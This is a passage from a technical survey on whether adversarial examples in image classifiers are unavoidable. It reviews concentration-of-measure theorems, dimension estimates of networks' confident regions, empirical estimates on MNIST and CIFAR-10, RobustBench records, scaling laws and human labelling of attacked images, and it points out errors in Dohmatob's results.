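The theorem of Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues on targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label, concerns inputs in the unit cube and assumes that every label's region fills at least some fraction V₀ of it. If an untargeted attack of Euclidean length ε comes with a guarantee from the cube's concentration of measure, a targeted attack has a similar guarantee at a length just above

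ε + √(ln(1/V₀)/π).

The extra term accounts for expanding the target region until it fills half the cube. For V₀ = 0.001 it is 1.5. It doesn't depend on the dimension, so the amount it adds to the mean squared change, compared with the untargeted attack, approaches zero as pictures get larger.

This guarantee again assumes a moderate maximum density, and the researchers' own measurements contradict that assumption. They argue that an accurate classifier must give each class a substantial part of the cube, but this doesn't follow if the pictures fill almost none of it. A network could be accurate on all real pictures and still assign nearly all the remaining space to one class.

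Targeted attacks needed a mean squared change between two and four times as large as untargeted ones, averaged over target labels. For VegSeed the ratio fell from 3.8 at 64 × 64 to 2.3 at 400 × 400, and for Food-30 from 3.6 to 2.6. For ResynthDB it fell from 3.5 to 2.3 at 128 × 128 and then rose to 3.9 at higher resolutions. The researchers attribute this rise to numerical error, since the perturbations were extremely small at those resolutions. For the hardest target label, the ratio was between 3 and 6.5. The attack remained practical for every pair of original and target labels.

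Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether fragility comes mainly from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images, or the design of neural networks.

### The inputs that a network assigns to a class

In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) look for the cause of adversarial examples in the networks. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to that class with more than 90% confidence, and they compare its dimension with that of natural images.

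To sample the set, they started from pictures of pure noise, with every value uniform between 0 and 1. They changed each picture in small steps that raised the network's confidence in the chosen label, keeping all values between 0 and 1, and stopped at 90%. They then estimated the dimension of the resulting samples in two ways:

- **Participation ratio:** (Σvᵢ)²/Σvᵢ², where vᵢ is the variance along the i-th principal component. Equal variance in m directions and none in the others gives m.
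- **Nearest-neighbour estimate:** this compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, which become more alike as the dimension grows. It is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with the dimension.

For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.8% accuracy and no robustness, the participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The nearest-neighbour estimates were at least 500 for the network and about 20 for natural images. On ImageNet, the participation ratio was above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528 for an ordinary network and about 20 for photographs. With CLIP, the ratio was above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and similar for a meaningless string of letters.

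The sampled pictures look like noise to people. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that networks confidently recognise exponentially many images that people would not. They propose that this causes adversarial examples, because a set that fills most of the input space has to pass close to every image.

They illustrate the idea with an ellipsoid that extends in d of the D dimensions of a unit cube and has its centre at a random point. Two random values between 0 and 1 have a mean squared difference of 1/6, so a random input is at a mean squared distance of D/6 from the centre. The ellipsoid can reduce the distance only in its own d directions. The mean squared distance from the input to the ellipsoid is therefore about

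(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii.

With D = 3,072 and radii between 6 and 30, the full-dimensional ellipsoid has roughly the estimated volume of the ordinary network's set. In simulations, the mean squared distance fell from about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids to about 50 for the full-dimensional one. The formula gives only 11 for the full-dimensional ellipsoid, because it approximates the ellipsoid as a sphere and so underestimates the effect of its short axes.

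The model supports the general idea but doesn't explain perturbations as small as those that fool real networks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas changing every value by 8/255, the usual limit for CIFAR-10, moves an input a distance of only 1.7. The size of the set also matters as much as its dimension. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a mean squared distance of about 470 from a random input, almost as much as a set with very few dimensions.

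### The test on 18 networks

If the explanation is right, more robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets that lie farther from other images. Salvatore and colleagues tested this on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of networks by accuracy under strong attacks.

Both predictions held. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the nearest-neighbour estimate fell to about 150. The squared distance from random noise to the set rose from near zero to about 600. Distances from natural images followed the same pattern but were slightly shorter. A group of ImageNet networks showed the same correlations.

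In the most robust networks, a few classes also produced recognisable pictures. One network with 71% robust accuracy produced recognisable samples of a horse, a dog and a deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80 respectively. Its other classes had higher ratios, and most of them did not produce recognisable samples.

However, moderate robustness doesn't seem to require a low dimension. A network with 43% robust accuracy had participation ratios from 1,397 to 3,016, depending on the class, and all its samples looked like noise.

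An earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?* (Fort, Cubuk and colleagues, 2022), found the opposite trend with a different method. It searched random flat slices of the input space for inputs that a network confidently assigns to a given class. The fewer dimensions a slice needs to meet this set of inputs, the higher the set's dimension. The estimated dimension was above 3,000 for all ten classes of a CIFAR-10 network. Estimates were higher for wider networks, networks trained on more data, and networks more resistant to noise and other corruptions.

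The two results can both be right. Random noise is less likely to push an input out of a larger confident region, but an attacker may also find it easier to push an input from another class into that region. The results show that whether more robust networks have lower-dimensional classes depends on the kind of robustness and on how the dimension is measured.

### Whether the cause lies in the networks

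The 18 networks perform the same task, but their robust accuracy ranges from zero to above 70%, so the task can't be what makes the weakest ones so fragile. This range doesn't show how far the best networks are from the limit set by the task, and the dimension estimates don't establish what causes the remaining errors.

The main difficulty is that sampling starts from uniform noise, which already has a participation ratio near 3,072. For the most fragile networks, the search barely changes the starting pictures before the network becomes confident, so the samples are almost the same noise and their participation ratio of 3,060 largely reflects the starting points. For a robust network, the search has to move the pictures much farther, in directions that depend on what the network has learned, and this can lower the ratio. Part of the correlation between dimension and robustness could therefore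 appear even if the complete sets had the same dimension.

The comparison with natural images is also uneven, because the networks' sets include every input the networks confidently assign to a class, while the natural sets contain only photographs. People would still recognise a cat in a photograph with a little noise added to every pixel, and the set of all such pictures has the full 3,072 dimensions. The participation ratio barely reflects these extra dimensions. If photographs have a ratio of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.25 per value, adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 raises the ratio only to about 13.

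For the same reason, a robust classifier can't literally confine its confident regions to 20 dimensions, because to stay confident under every permitted perturbation, the region must contain a full-dimensional ball around each image. Dimension is also a poor guide to volume. A cube of side 0.01 has all 3,072 dimensions but a volume of only 10⁻⁶¹⁴⁴, so the estimates don't establish how many more images the networks accept than people do.

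The correlation across networks also doesn't show whether low dimension causes robustness or the reverse. Adversarial training could reduce the dimension as a side effect of making a network robust. Nobody trained these 18 networks to have low-dimensional sets. A more direct test would be to train networks to shrink those sets without showing them any attacks, and then measure their robust accuracy.

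Success in that test would indicate that the networks cause much of the vulnerability, but it wouldn't prove that a fully robust classifier exists. That depends on the distance between the classes. Two classes shaped like thin slabs can have almost no volume, but if the slabs cross, no classifier can reliably tell the classes apart where they overlap.

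## How far the limits bind on image datasets

The limit for concentrated spaces depends on how quickly small sets grow as nearby points are added. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of photographs, so researchers can't calculate this growth rate, but they can estimate it from samples. On the standard image datasets, concentration of measure explains only a small part of the robust error of real networks.

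### Searching for a set that grows slowly

Let h(a, ε) be the smallest probability that the ε-neighbourhood of a set can have when the set itself has probability at least a. Under the error-region definition, every classifier with an ordinary error of a or more has a robust error of at least h(a, ε). In the earlier Gaussian example, h(1%, 2.33) is 50%.

Nobody can search through all possible sets of images, but a single set is enough to put an upper bound on h. If a set with a probability of 1% has a neighbourhood with a probability of 2%, then h is at most 2%. Concentration of measure then can't explain why a classifier with 1% error has a robust error of 20%. A search that finds only sets that grow quickly shows much less, because it may have missed one that grows more slowly.

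In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, the final version of their paper on the concentric spheres, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) found a slowly growing set for the MNIST digits. They took the direction along which the training pictures vary most and placed a flat boundary across it, with 1% of the pictures on the far side. This half-space also held about 1% of the test pictures, and the mean Euclidean distance from a test picture to it was 6.59. An ordinary convolutional network had a lower error rate of 0.7%, but the mean distance to its nearest error was only 1.3.

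The direction of the boundary matters because the pictures of digits vary far more in some directions than in others. A half-space across a direction with little variation contained only 0.01% of the pictures, yet the pictures were on average 0.084 away from it. On a sphere, by contrast, all half-spaces with the same probability are equally far from a typical point.

Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network had an error rate of 1.4%, and the mean distance to the nearest error found by the attack was about 5.0. The attack may have missed closer errors, so the true distance is probably smaller. Even so, the result suggests that adversarial training can push errors much farther away without making them rarer. That would be impossible if the errors were already as far away as concentration allows.

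### Simple sets and held-out pictures

A search over complicated sets would give meaningless results. For example, a set of tiny balls around 1% of the training pictures contains 1% of the sample, and its neighbourhood may contain no other training picture. But a new picture would almost never fall inside one of the balls, so the set's true probability is close to zero.

Mahloujifar, Zhang, Mahmoody and Evans addressed this problem in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They proved that the search is accurate for a family of sets if both the sets and their neighbourhoods are simple enough, for instance if both have a small VC dimension relative to the sample size. If the family becomes richer while the sample grows fast enough, the answer converges to h. They also tried sets defined by neural networks, for which no such guarantee is known, and got widely different results on training and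 test images.

Held-out pictures can also be used to check the search's result. Once the search has fixed a set, the share of held-out pictures within ε of it is an unbiased estimate of the probability of the set's ε-neighbourhood. With 10,000 held-out pictures, the estimate is usually accurate to within a percentage point. The optima from conflict graphs have no such check and tend to be too low on a finite sample.

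For ℓ∞ perturbations, the researchers looked for error sets that lie outside a number of boxes:

1. Rank the training pictures by the distance to their 50th nearest neighbour, and keep the fraction in the densest regions.
2. Divide these pictures into clusters and draw a box around each.
3. Treat everything outside the boxes as the error set, and adjust the fraction in step 1 until this set holds the required share of pictures.

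If the error set is everything outside a collection of boxes, its ε-neighbourhood is easy to calculate, because it is everything outside the same boxes with each side moved inwards by ε. For Euclidean perturbations, the error set was built from balls centred on training images, one ball at a time.

On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 8/255, they found an error set that held 5.9% of the test pictures and had a neighbourhood holding 18.1%. They also matched the ordinary error of the networks built by Madry and colleagues:

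| Dataset and ℓ∞ limit | Network: ordinary error | Network: robust error | Set found: share of pictures | Set found: share in neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.35% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

Concentration therefore can't account for the CIFAR-10 network's robust error. The researchers also suggested that the MNIST network was close to the limit, but this doesn't follow, because a better search might have found a set that grows more slowly.

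The results for Euclidean distance left even more room for improvement. On MNIST with an ε of 1.5, a set containing 1.1% of the pictures grew to 2.1%, while a leading network with 1% ordinary error had a robust error of 20%. On CIFAR-10 with an ε of 0.49, the set grew only from 5.1% to 5.8%.

The box search fitted its boxes too closely to the training sample. At 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the neighbourhood held 19.8% of the training pictures but 28.8% of the test pictures. The researchers also used the test pictures to choose the number of boxes, which makes the reported growth slightly too small.

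### Half-spaces instead of boxes

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, obtained much lower estimates from simpler sets. They began by extending the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to any Gaussian distribution with a positive definite covariance matrix Σ and any ℓp norm with p ≥ 2, including ℓ∞:

P(E_ε) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + ε/s).

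Here s is the largest factor by which the matrix Σ^(1/2) can stretch a vector, measured in the same norm as the perturbation. For Euclidean distance, s is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation, and the half-spaces that grow most slowly have boundaries perpendicular to that direction. For a standard Gaussian and the ℓ∞ norm, s is 1, and the slowest-growing half-space depends on a single coordinate.

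The distance from a point to a half-space has a simple formula. If the half-space contains the points with w·x + b ≤ 0, a point x outside it lies at an ℓ∞ distance of

(w·x + b) / Σ|wᵢ|.

A half-space therefore grows slowly only if the pictures vary a lot along its direction w compared with the sum of the absolute weights of w. Prescott and colleagues took the principal components of the training pictures as candidates for w. They also raised the weights of each component to various powers, which can shift most of the weight onto fewer pixels. For each candidate, they set b so that the half-space held the required share of pictures, then kept the half-space whose neighbourhood held the fewest pictures.

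One test of the method used 30,000 samples from a standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions, where the theorem gives the exact answer. For a set with probability 5% and an ℓ∞ perturbation of 1, the neighbourhood must have a probability of at least 25.95%. The half-space search found a set that held 5.2% of the test samples and gave 26.4% for its neighbourhood, while the box search gave 89.8%. About 1,000 samples were enough to bring the half-space estimate within a percentage point of the exact value.

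The image results improved just as clearly. The table gives the share of test pictures in the neighbourhood of the best set each method found. These sets contained about 1% of the pictures for MNIST and 5%, with some variation, for the other datasets.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ limit | Outside boxes | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 3.6% | 1.4% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 7.2% | 1.8% |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 9.9% | 2.0% |
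| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 8.1% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 18.1% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 28.8% | 7.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 17.5% | 8.0% |
| SVHN | 0.01 | 10.2% | 5.6% |

On MNIST at 0.3, the estimated limit falls from 7.2% to 1.8%, so the network with a robust error of 10.7% was not close to the limit after all. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the robust error that concentration forces on a classifier with about 5% ordinary error is at most about 6.3%. When Prescott and colleagues published their results, the best CIFAR-10 network listed by RobustBench had a robust error of 34%.

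Prescott and colleagues divide the error in such an estimate into three parts: the best set may lie outside the chosen family, the search may miss the best set in the family, and the sample may misrepresent the distribution. The first two can only make the estimated limit too high. The third can make it too low, but the held-out images keep this error small.

The limit is weak under the ℓ∞ norm because concentration can't force much extra error on any dataset in which at least one pixel varies much more than ε. Suppose one pixel's value is roughly normal across the dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.25, and a classifier errs exactly when this value is among the lowest 5%. An adversary with an ε of 8/255 can shift the value by only an eighth of a standard deviation, which raises the error rate from 5% to 6.4%.

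The example also shows how artificial a slowly growing error set can be. No trained network makes all its mistakes on pictures with a dark top-left corner. The set proves that concentration allows such a classifier, but building one would require knowing the true label of every other picture, including every perturbed one.

### Errors where labels are uncertain

*Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (Zhang and Evans, 2021) made this objection precise. The function h depends only on the inputs, so assigning the labels at random would not change it. But whether a classifier can learn to be robust also depends on the labels.

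They illustrate the problem with two Gaussian classes. The centres are at distance 2 from the origin, as in the earlier task, but each input's true label is now that of the nearer centre. The slowest-growing error set lies at the far end of one class, where inputs are easiest to classify. If it contains 1% of all inputs, it grows to 7.3% at a Euclidean ε of 1. A strip around the true boundary, where a classifier is more likely to err, grows from 1% to 18% at the same ε.

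To find out where real errors occur, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. They define the label uncertainty of a picture as

1 − (share of people who chose the assigned label) + (share who chose the most popular other label).

If 70% of people call a picture a cat, 20% a dog and 10% a frog, the picture's uncertainty is 0.5 when the dataset's label is "cat" and 1.5 when it is "dog". The uncertainty is 0 if everyone agrees with the dataset's label, 1 if that label ties with the most popular alternative, and 2 if everyone chooses the same other label.

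More than 80% of the test pictures score below 0.1, and about 2% score above 0.7. The paper also reports about 400 pictures above 1.2, which can't be right, since 2% of 10,000 is only 200. The mean score is below 0.1 for all pictures, but between 0.17 and 0.23 for those that leading robust networks mislabel. The mean for mislabelled pictures rises as networks become more accurate, because a larger share of the remaining mistakes are on ambiguous pictures.

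Zhang and Evans therefore repeated the search, this time requiring the error set to have a mean uncertainty of at least 0.17. They searched on half of the 10,000 pictures and checked the results on the other half, building error sets from cubes for ℓ∞ perturbations and from balls for Euclidean ones. The next table gives the highest robust accuracy they found for error sets holding about 5% of the pictures.

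| Perturbation limit | Without the condition | With the condition |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 93.9% | 92.6% |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
| Euclidean, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Euclidean, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

For a classifier with 8% ordinary error, the condition lowered the estimated limit on robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255 from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time had about the same ordinary error and a robust accuracy of 66%, so the condition closed a third of the gap between the estimated limit and the network's robust accuracy.

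Zhang and Evans's estimates are lower bounds on the highest robust accuracy the condition allows, although they call them upper bounds on robust accuracy. A set whose neighbourhood holds 18% of the pictures shows that a robust accuracy of 82% is compatible with the condition. It doesn't rule out 90%, because a set with a smaller neighbourhood may also meet the condition. The search could plausibly have missed such a set, since it had only 5,000 pictures and didn't use half-spaces. On MNIST, a similar gap disappeared once Prescott and colleagues searched better sets.

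The condition is also easier to meet than it seems. An error set reaches a mean of 0.17 if one picture in seven scores 1.2 and the rest score 0 because everyone agrees about them. The threshold is based on the mistakes of existing networks, and a future network might make different ones.

Ambiguous pictures can explain only part of the vulnerability. Fewer than a fifth of the test pictures score above 0.1, so if a network has a robust error of 34%, its failures on clear pictures make up at least 14% of the test set. Zhang and Evans also let a network decline to answer on the 2% of pictures with scores above 0.7. Ordinary accuracy rose from 89.7% on all pictures to 90.3% on the rest, and robust accuracy rose from 59.5% to 60.4%. The network had already failed on most of the excluded pictures, so its robust accuracy came close to the highest possible value, 60.7%, but the gain was small because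 so few pictures were excluded.

Applying this approach to other datasets would require many human labels per image. Zhang and Evans tried to replace them with an automatic method for finding labelling mistakes, but its results matched human uncertainty only weakly.

### The best networks

RobustBench measures robust accuracy with AutoAttack, a fixed combination of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) describes it as still the standard tool for this purpose. The table gives the best CIFAR-10 results at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 by year of publication:

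| Year | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| 2019 | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 2021 | 92.2% | 66.6% |
| 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
| 2024 | 93.7% | 73.7% |

The 2024 network still led the ranking in April 2026. Ordinary and robust accuracy rose together over these years, so any conflict between them on CIFAR-10 had not yet stopped progress.

These numbers can be too high if a stronger attack exists. A modified version of the leading network scored 75.3% under AutoAttack, which would have ranked it first, but attacks adapted to the modification reduced its accuracy to 73.1%.

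We can now compare the leading network with the estimates for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Basis | Ordinary error | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Set outside boxes | 5.9% | 81.9% |
| Half-space | 5.2% | 93.7% |
| Cubes with uncertain labels | 4.9% | 91.0% |
| Cubes with uncertain labels | 8% | 82% |
| Best network, measured | 6.3% | 73.7% |

The network's robust error exceeds its ordinary error by 20 percentage points. Concentration can make less than two points of this gap unavoidable, because the single-pixel error set grows only from 6.3% to 8.0%. Even the lowest estimate in the table is about eight points above what the network achieves.

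On ImageNet, with the usual ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 4/255, the best robust accuracy in mid-2024 was about 60%. The concentration studies give no estimate for ImageNet, but the single-pixel argument also applies. With the same standard deviation of 0.25, an error set containing 20% of the images grows to about 22%, so a robust accuracy of 78% is still possible.

### Whether larger networks would close the gap

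The 2024 record came from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, who wanted to know why the CIFAR-10 problem remained unsolved. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

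where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training pictures. The constant E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones.

Part of the earlier shortfall came from inefficient training. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%. More computation then raised it to the record of 73.7%.

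The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024.

This prediction extrapolates from one training method and one family of networks to about a billion times the computation of the record run, so it doesn't establish a limit set by the task. The constant E could reflect the weaknesses of that method as easily as the difficulty of the task. A different design might level off higher, or reach the same level with far less computation.

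### What people see in attacked pictures

Human vision is not completely robust either, and Bartoldson and colleagues summarise two studies in which altered images misled people. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues used perturbations made with ordinary networks, which fooled people only when they had little time to look. In 2023, Gaziv and colleagues found that small Euclidean perturbations of ImageNet photographs can mislead people, especially if the attack targets a robust network. Extra time may not help with such pictures.

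Bartoldson and colleagues looked for the same effect on CIFAR-10. Their best network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three team members labelled the attacked versions of these pictures and then the originals, marking each label as high or low confidence. GPT-4, a language model that can process images, also labelled the attacked versions.

The three people classified about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, and GPT-4 about 44%. The people's accuracy was 25% lower than on the original pictures. If they had also been right about all 7,371 pictures on which the network withstood the attack, their average accuracy over the whole test set would have been 90.5%.

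The researchers counted an attacked picture as valid if at least two of the four participants labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. The other 727 pictures were invalid. Some no longer showed any clear object. For 39% of the invalid pictures, most participants gave the same wrong answer as the network, and these pictures often clearly showed an object of the wrong class. One altered picture of a horse, for instance, no longer looked like a horse to the participants.

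Attacks on robust networks probably have this effect because the networks have learned to ignore many patterns that people can't see. To change such a network's answer, an attack has to alter features that people also use.

Removing the invalid pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. The rise for people is partly circular, because their own answers determined which pictures were valid. The list of invalid pictures also depends on the network under attack, so a different network would need a new one.

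The human estimate of 90.5% is close to the level at which the scaling formula flattens out. Bartoldson and colleagues take this agreement as support for both, but the support is weaker than it looks. Three researchers are a small and unusual sample, and they also mislabelled more than a tenth of the original images, so the attack didn't cause all their mistakes. On the other hand, AutoAttack targeted the network, not the participants. An attack designed to mislead people could lower their accuracy further, so 90.5% doesn't measure human robust accuracy.

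The invalid pictures also don't prove that every classifier must fail on them. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training pictures from different classes are too far apart to conflict at 8/255. An altered horse that looks like a bird may therefore be more than 8/255 away from every real picture of a bird, and a classifier could in principle recognise it as a horse from traces of the original that people don't notice.

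If an attack changes a picture of a horse so that it really looks like a bird, a classifier that labels images as people do will label it "bird". The benchmark counts this as an error because it compares the answer with the original picture's label.

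## Other norms, curved spaces and quantum states

The CIFAR-10 benchmark limits the largest change to any pixel value, the ℓ∞ norm, but most of the theorems use Euclidean distance. A bound on the distance to an error matters only if it is small compared with the usual distance between inputs, and whether it is small can depend on the norm. The same comparison is needed for curved spaces and the states of a quantum computer.

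### Why dimension gives an ℓ∞ adversary little help

Suppose the inputs are standard Gaussian and a classifier errs exactly when the first coordinate is above 2.33, which happens 1% of the time. The median input is then 2.33 from an error in both norms, however many coordinates the inputs have, as in the earlier comparison of two half-spaces.

This distance is small in the Euclidean norm, where a typical input has length √n, but large in the ℓ∞ norm, where an adversary who can change every coordinate by that much could set about 98% of them to zero. At ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, the classifier's robust error is only 1.3%. Prescott and colleagues proved an inequality for ℓp norms which shows that no other error set with the same probability grows more slowly, so 1.3% is the lowest robust error possible for that probability in every dimension.

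A Euclidean limit also holds for ℓ∞ at the same ε, because a vector's largest entry never exceeds its length. An ℓ∞ adversary can also use perturbations with a much larger Euclidean length, up to ε√n, but reaching that maximum requires changing every coordinate. How much this helps the adversary depends on the direction of the boundary. If a flat boundary depends equally on k coordinates, its ℓ∞ distance from an input is the Euclidean distance divided by √k. In 3,072 dimensions, the median ℓ∞ distance to an error set of 1% is 2.33 for k = 1, 0.23 for k = 100 and 0.042 when the boundary uses every coordinate. For a boundary in a random direction, it is about 0.053. High dimension therefore makes many classifiers fragile under ℓ∞, but a limit on all classifiers must also hold for one that uses a single coordinate.

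Shafahi and colleagues proved a version of their cube theorem for each norm. The table shows the results of applying their inequalities to a set that fills half of the cube in 3,072 dimensions.

| Measure of distance | Typical distance between two random points | Distance within which 99% of points must reach the set |
|---|---|---|
| Number of values changed | 3,072 | 128 |
| Sum of the changes (ℓ1) | 1,024 | 51 |
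| Euclidean | 22.6 | 0.93 |
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 0.98 | 0.93 |

The guaranteed distance is 4% to 5% of the typical distance under the first three measures, but over 90% under ℓ∞, so the guarantee is useless under ℓ∞.

The ℓ∞ bound is nearly tight. In the earlier example, the class is the half of the cube where the first pixel is below 0.5. At ε = 0.1, its neighbourhood fills 60% of the cube, just above the lower bound of 59.9%.

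The ℓ∞ bound becomes stronger if the classifier assigns a class only a small region. With 1,000 labels, at least one label gets no more than a thousandth of the cube. If the corresponding class has a density of at most 1,000, at least 23% of its inputs are mislabelled or vulnerable at ε = 8/255, and at least 58% at ε = 0.1. Shafahi and colleagues consider regions this small realistic for ImageNet. The density condition is harder to meet, because the measured image classes fill far less than a thousandth of the cube.

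They also describe the ℓ∞ guarantees on the unit sphere as much stronger than those on the cube. Most of this difference comes from scale. In 3,072 dimensions, half of the sphere lies within 0.042 of any error set covering 1% of it, but a typical coordinate is about 0.018, so the adversary again needs a perturbation 2.33 times the typical size of a coordinate.

### A limit based on transport cost

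Dohmatob (2018), in *Limitations of adversarial robustness*, looked for one condition that would cover most of the known limits, including those on curved spaces. The resulting "strong no free lunch" theorem assumes that each class distribution μ satisfies Talagrand's transport-cost inequality: for some constant σ and every distribution ν that has a density relative to μ,

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ √(2 KL(ν‖μ)).

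Here W₂ is the root-mean-square distance that mass has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. KL is the relative entropy, which measures how much ν departs from μ. If ν is the part of the class inside a set of probability b, KL is ln(1/b). By the inequality, the whole class can then move into any set containing 1% of it at a root-mean-square distance of at most 3.03σ.

The theorem follows in a few steps. Let B be the set of inputs that the classifier gives a wrong label for this class, with probability b, and let A be the set of inputs farther than ε from B. Moving mass from B to A takes a distance of at least ε. Moving it from B to the whole class and then from the whole class to A takes at most

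σ√(2 ln(1/b)) + σ√(2 ln(1/P(A))).

This sum must therefore be at least ε. Writing ε₀ for σ√(2 ln(1/b)) and rearranging gives, for every ε ≥ ε₀,

robust accuracy on the class = P(A) ≤ exp(−(ε − ε₀)²/(2σ²)).

For σ = 1 and an error rate of 1%, the more general theorem implies that at least half of the class is mislabelled or vulnerable at ε = 4.21, and at least 99% at ε = 6.07. The Gaussian inequality gives 2.33 and 4.65, so the general theorem is moderately weaker. The general theorem also places no limit on a classifier that makes no errors, because ε₀ is then infinite. Dohmatob acknowledges this in the October 2019 slides *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples*.

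The theorem's bound on the mean distance to an error contains a mistake. The proof gives ε₀ + σ√(π/2), but the statement drops a factor of √2 from ε₀. For a standard Gaussian class and an error rate of 1 in 10¹⁵, the printed formula gives a maximum mean distance of 7.13, but the mean distance to a half-space of errors is 7.94.

Dohmatob also considers an adversary who has to keep only the average perturbation below ε, and so can perturb some inputs more than others. The limit still holds, because this adversary is at least as strong as one who has to keep every perturbation below ε. For a standard Gaussian class whose errors fill a half-space containing 1% of its probability, the robust error is 9% if every perturbation is limited to 1, and about 59% if only the average is.

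### Which classes satisfy the inequality

Dohmatob lists several sufficient conditions:

- **Log-concave densities:** the density is e^(−v), where v curves upwards by at least 1/σ² in every direction. For a Gaussian class, σ is the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation.
- **Positively curved spaces:** the class is uniform over a space whose Ricci curvature, a measure of how strongly the space bends nearby paths together, is at least 1/σ². A sphere of radius r and dimension m has σ = r/√(m − 1).
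- **Smooth generators:** if a map stretches distances by at most a factor L, it turns a class with constant σ into one with constant Lσ.

For the inner sphere in the 500-dimensional concentric spheres task, σ is about 0.045. At a 1% error rate, this gives an upper bound of 0.19 on the mean distance to an error, about twice the exact limit of 0.10.

The list of positively curved spaces includes tori, which is another error, because a flat torus has zero Ricci curvature. The theorem still applies to tori under its condition on smooth generators. A torus is a cube with opposite faces joined, so the earlier map from Gaussian vectors to the cube can be used here and gives σ = 0.4 in every dimension.

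Dohmatob's list also includes all compact Lie groups, which are bounded, smooth families of symmetries such as the rotations of a space. But a space can satisfy the inequality for some σ without giving a useful limit. A circle of radius 1 is a compact Lie group with σ = 1. For an error rate of 1%, the theorem gives no information until ε reaches 3.03, which is close to the maximum distance between two points on the circle, 3.14.

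A class made of disconnected clusters doesn't satisfy the inequality for any σ. Suppose a class consists of two equally likely points a distance D apart, and a small share δ of the mass moves from one to the other. The root-mean-square distance is D√δ, but the square root of the relative entropy shrinks in proportion to δ, so the ratio of the first to the second grows without limit as δ approaches zero.

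This also undermines Dohmatob's claim that the result of Tsipras and colleagues is a special case. In their task, the strong feature takes only the values 1 and −1, so each class has two disconnected parts, and their theorem needs its own proof.

### The ℓ∞ corollary is false

Dohmatob's corollary for an ℓ∞ adversary divides the critical distance ε₀ by √n, where n is the dimension. For a standard Gaussian class in 10,000 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the corollary implies a robust accuracy of at most 1% at ε = 0.061. But a classifier that errs only when the first coordinate is above 2.33 has a robust accuracy of 98.8% at that ε.

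No assumption resolves the conflict, because the corollary adds only the requirement that the space be flat, and this example meets all its premises. The work appeared at a 2019 conference under the title *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness*, and the slides from October 2019 repeat the corollary without further conditions.

The proof compares the two norms incorrectly. A perturbation that changes every coordinate by at most ε has a Euclidean length of at most ε√n, so the error set's ℓ∞ neighbourhood of radius ε lies inside its Euclidean neighbourhood of radius ε√n. The proof uses the opposite inclusion, which fails because a perturbation of length ε√n can change a single coordinate by ε√n. For norms above ℓ2, only the Euclidean bound remains, with no gain from the dimension. The corollary does hold for norms from ℓ1 to ℓ2, where the inclusion that the proof needs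 is true.

Dohmatob's experiments seemed to support the corollary. In the simulated task, every coordinate carries the same weak evidence about the class, so a good classifier averages them all. Its boundary then depends on every coordinate, and dividing by √n is correct in that case. As the ℓ∞ perturbation grew, a network with 98% accuracy on MNIST lost accuracy slowly at first and then abruptly. Dohmatob suggests that the digits may be concentrated enough for the theorem to apply, but a fragile network would show the same pattern on data without concentration. The half-space found by Prescott and colleagues contains only 1.8% of the MNIST test images after it is expanded by an ε of 0.3, so concentration can't be the main cause of the lost accuracy.

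### Lévy families

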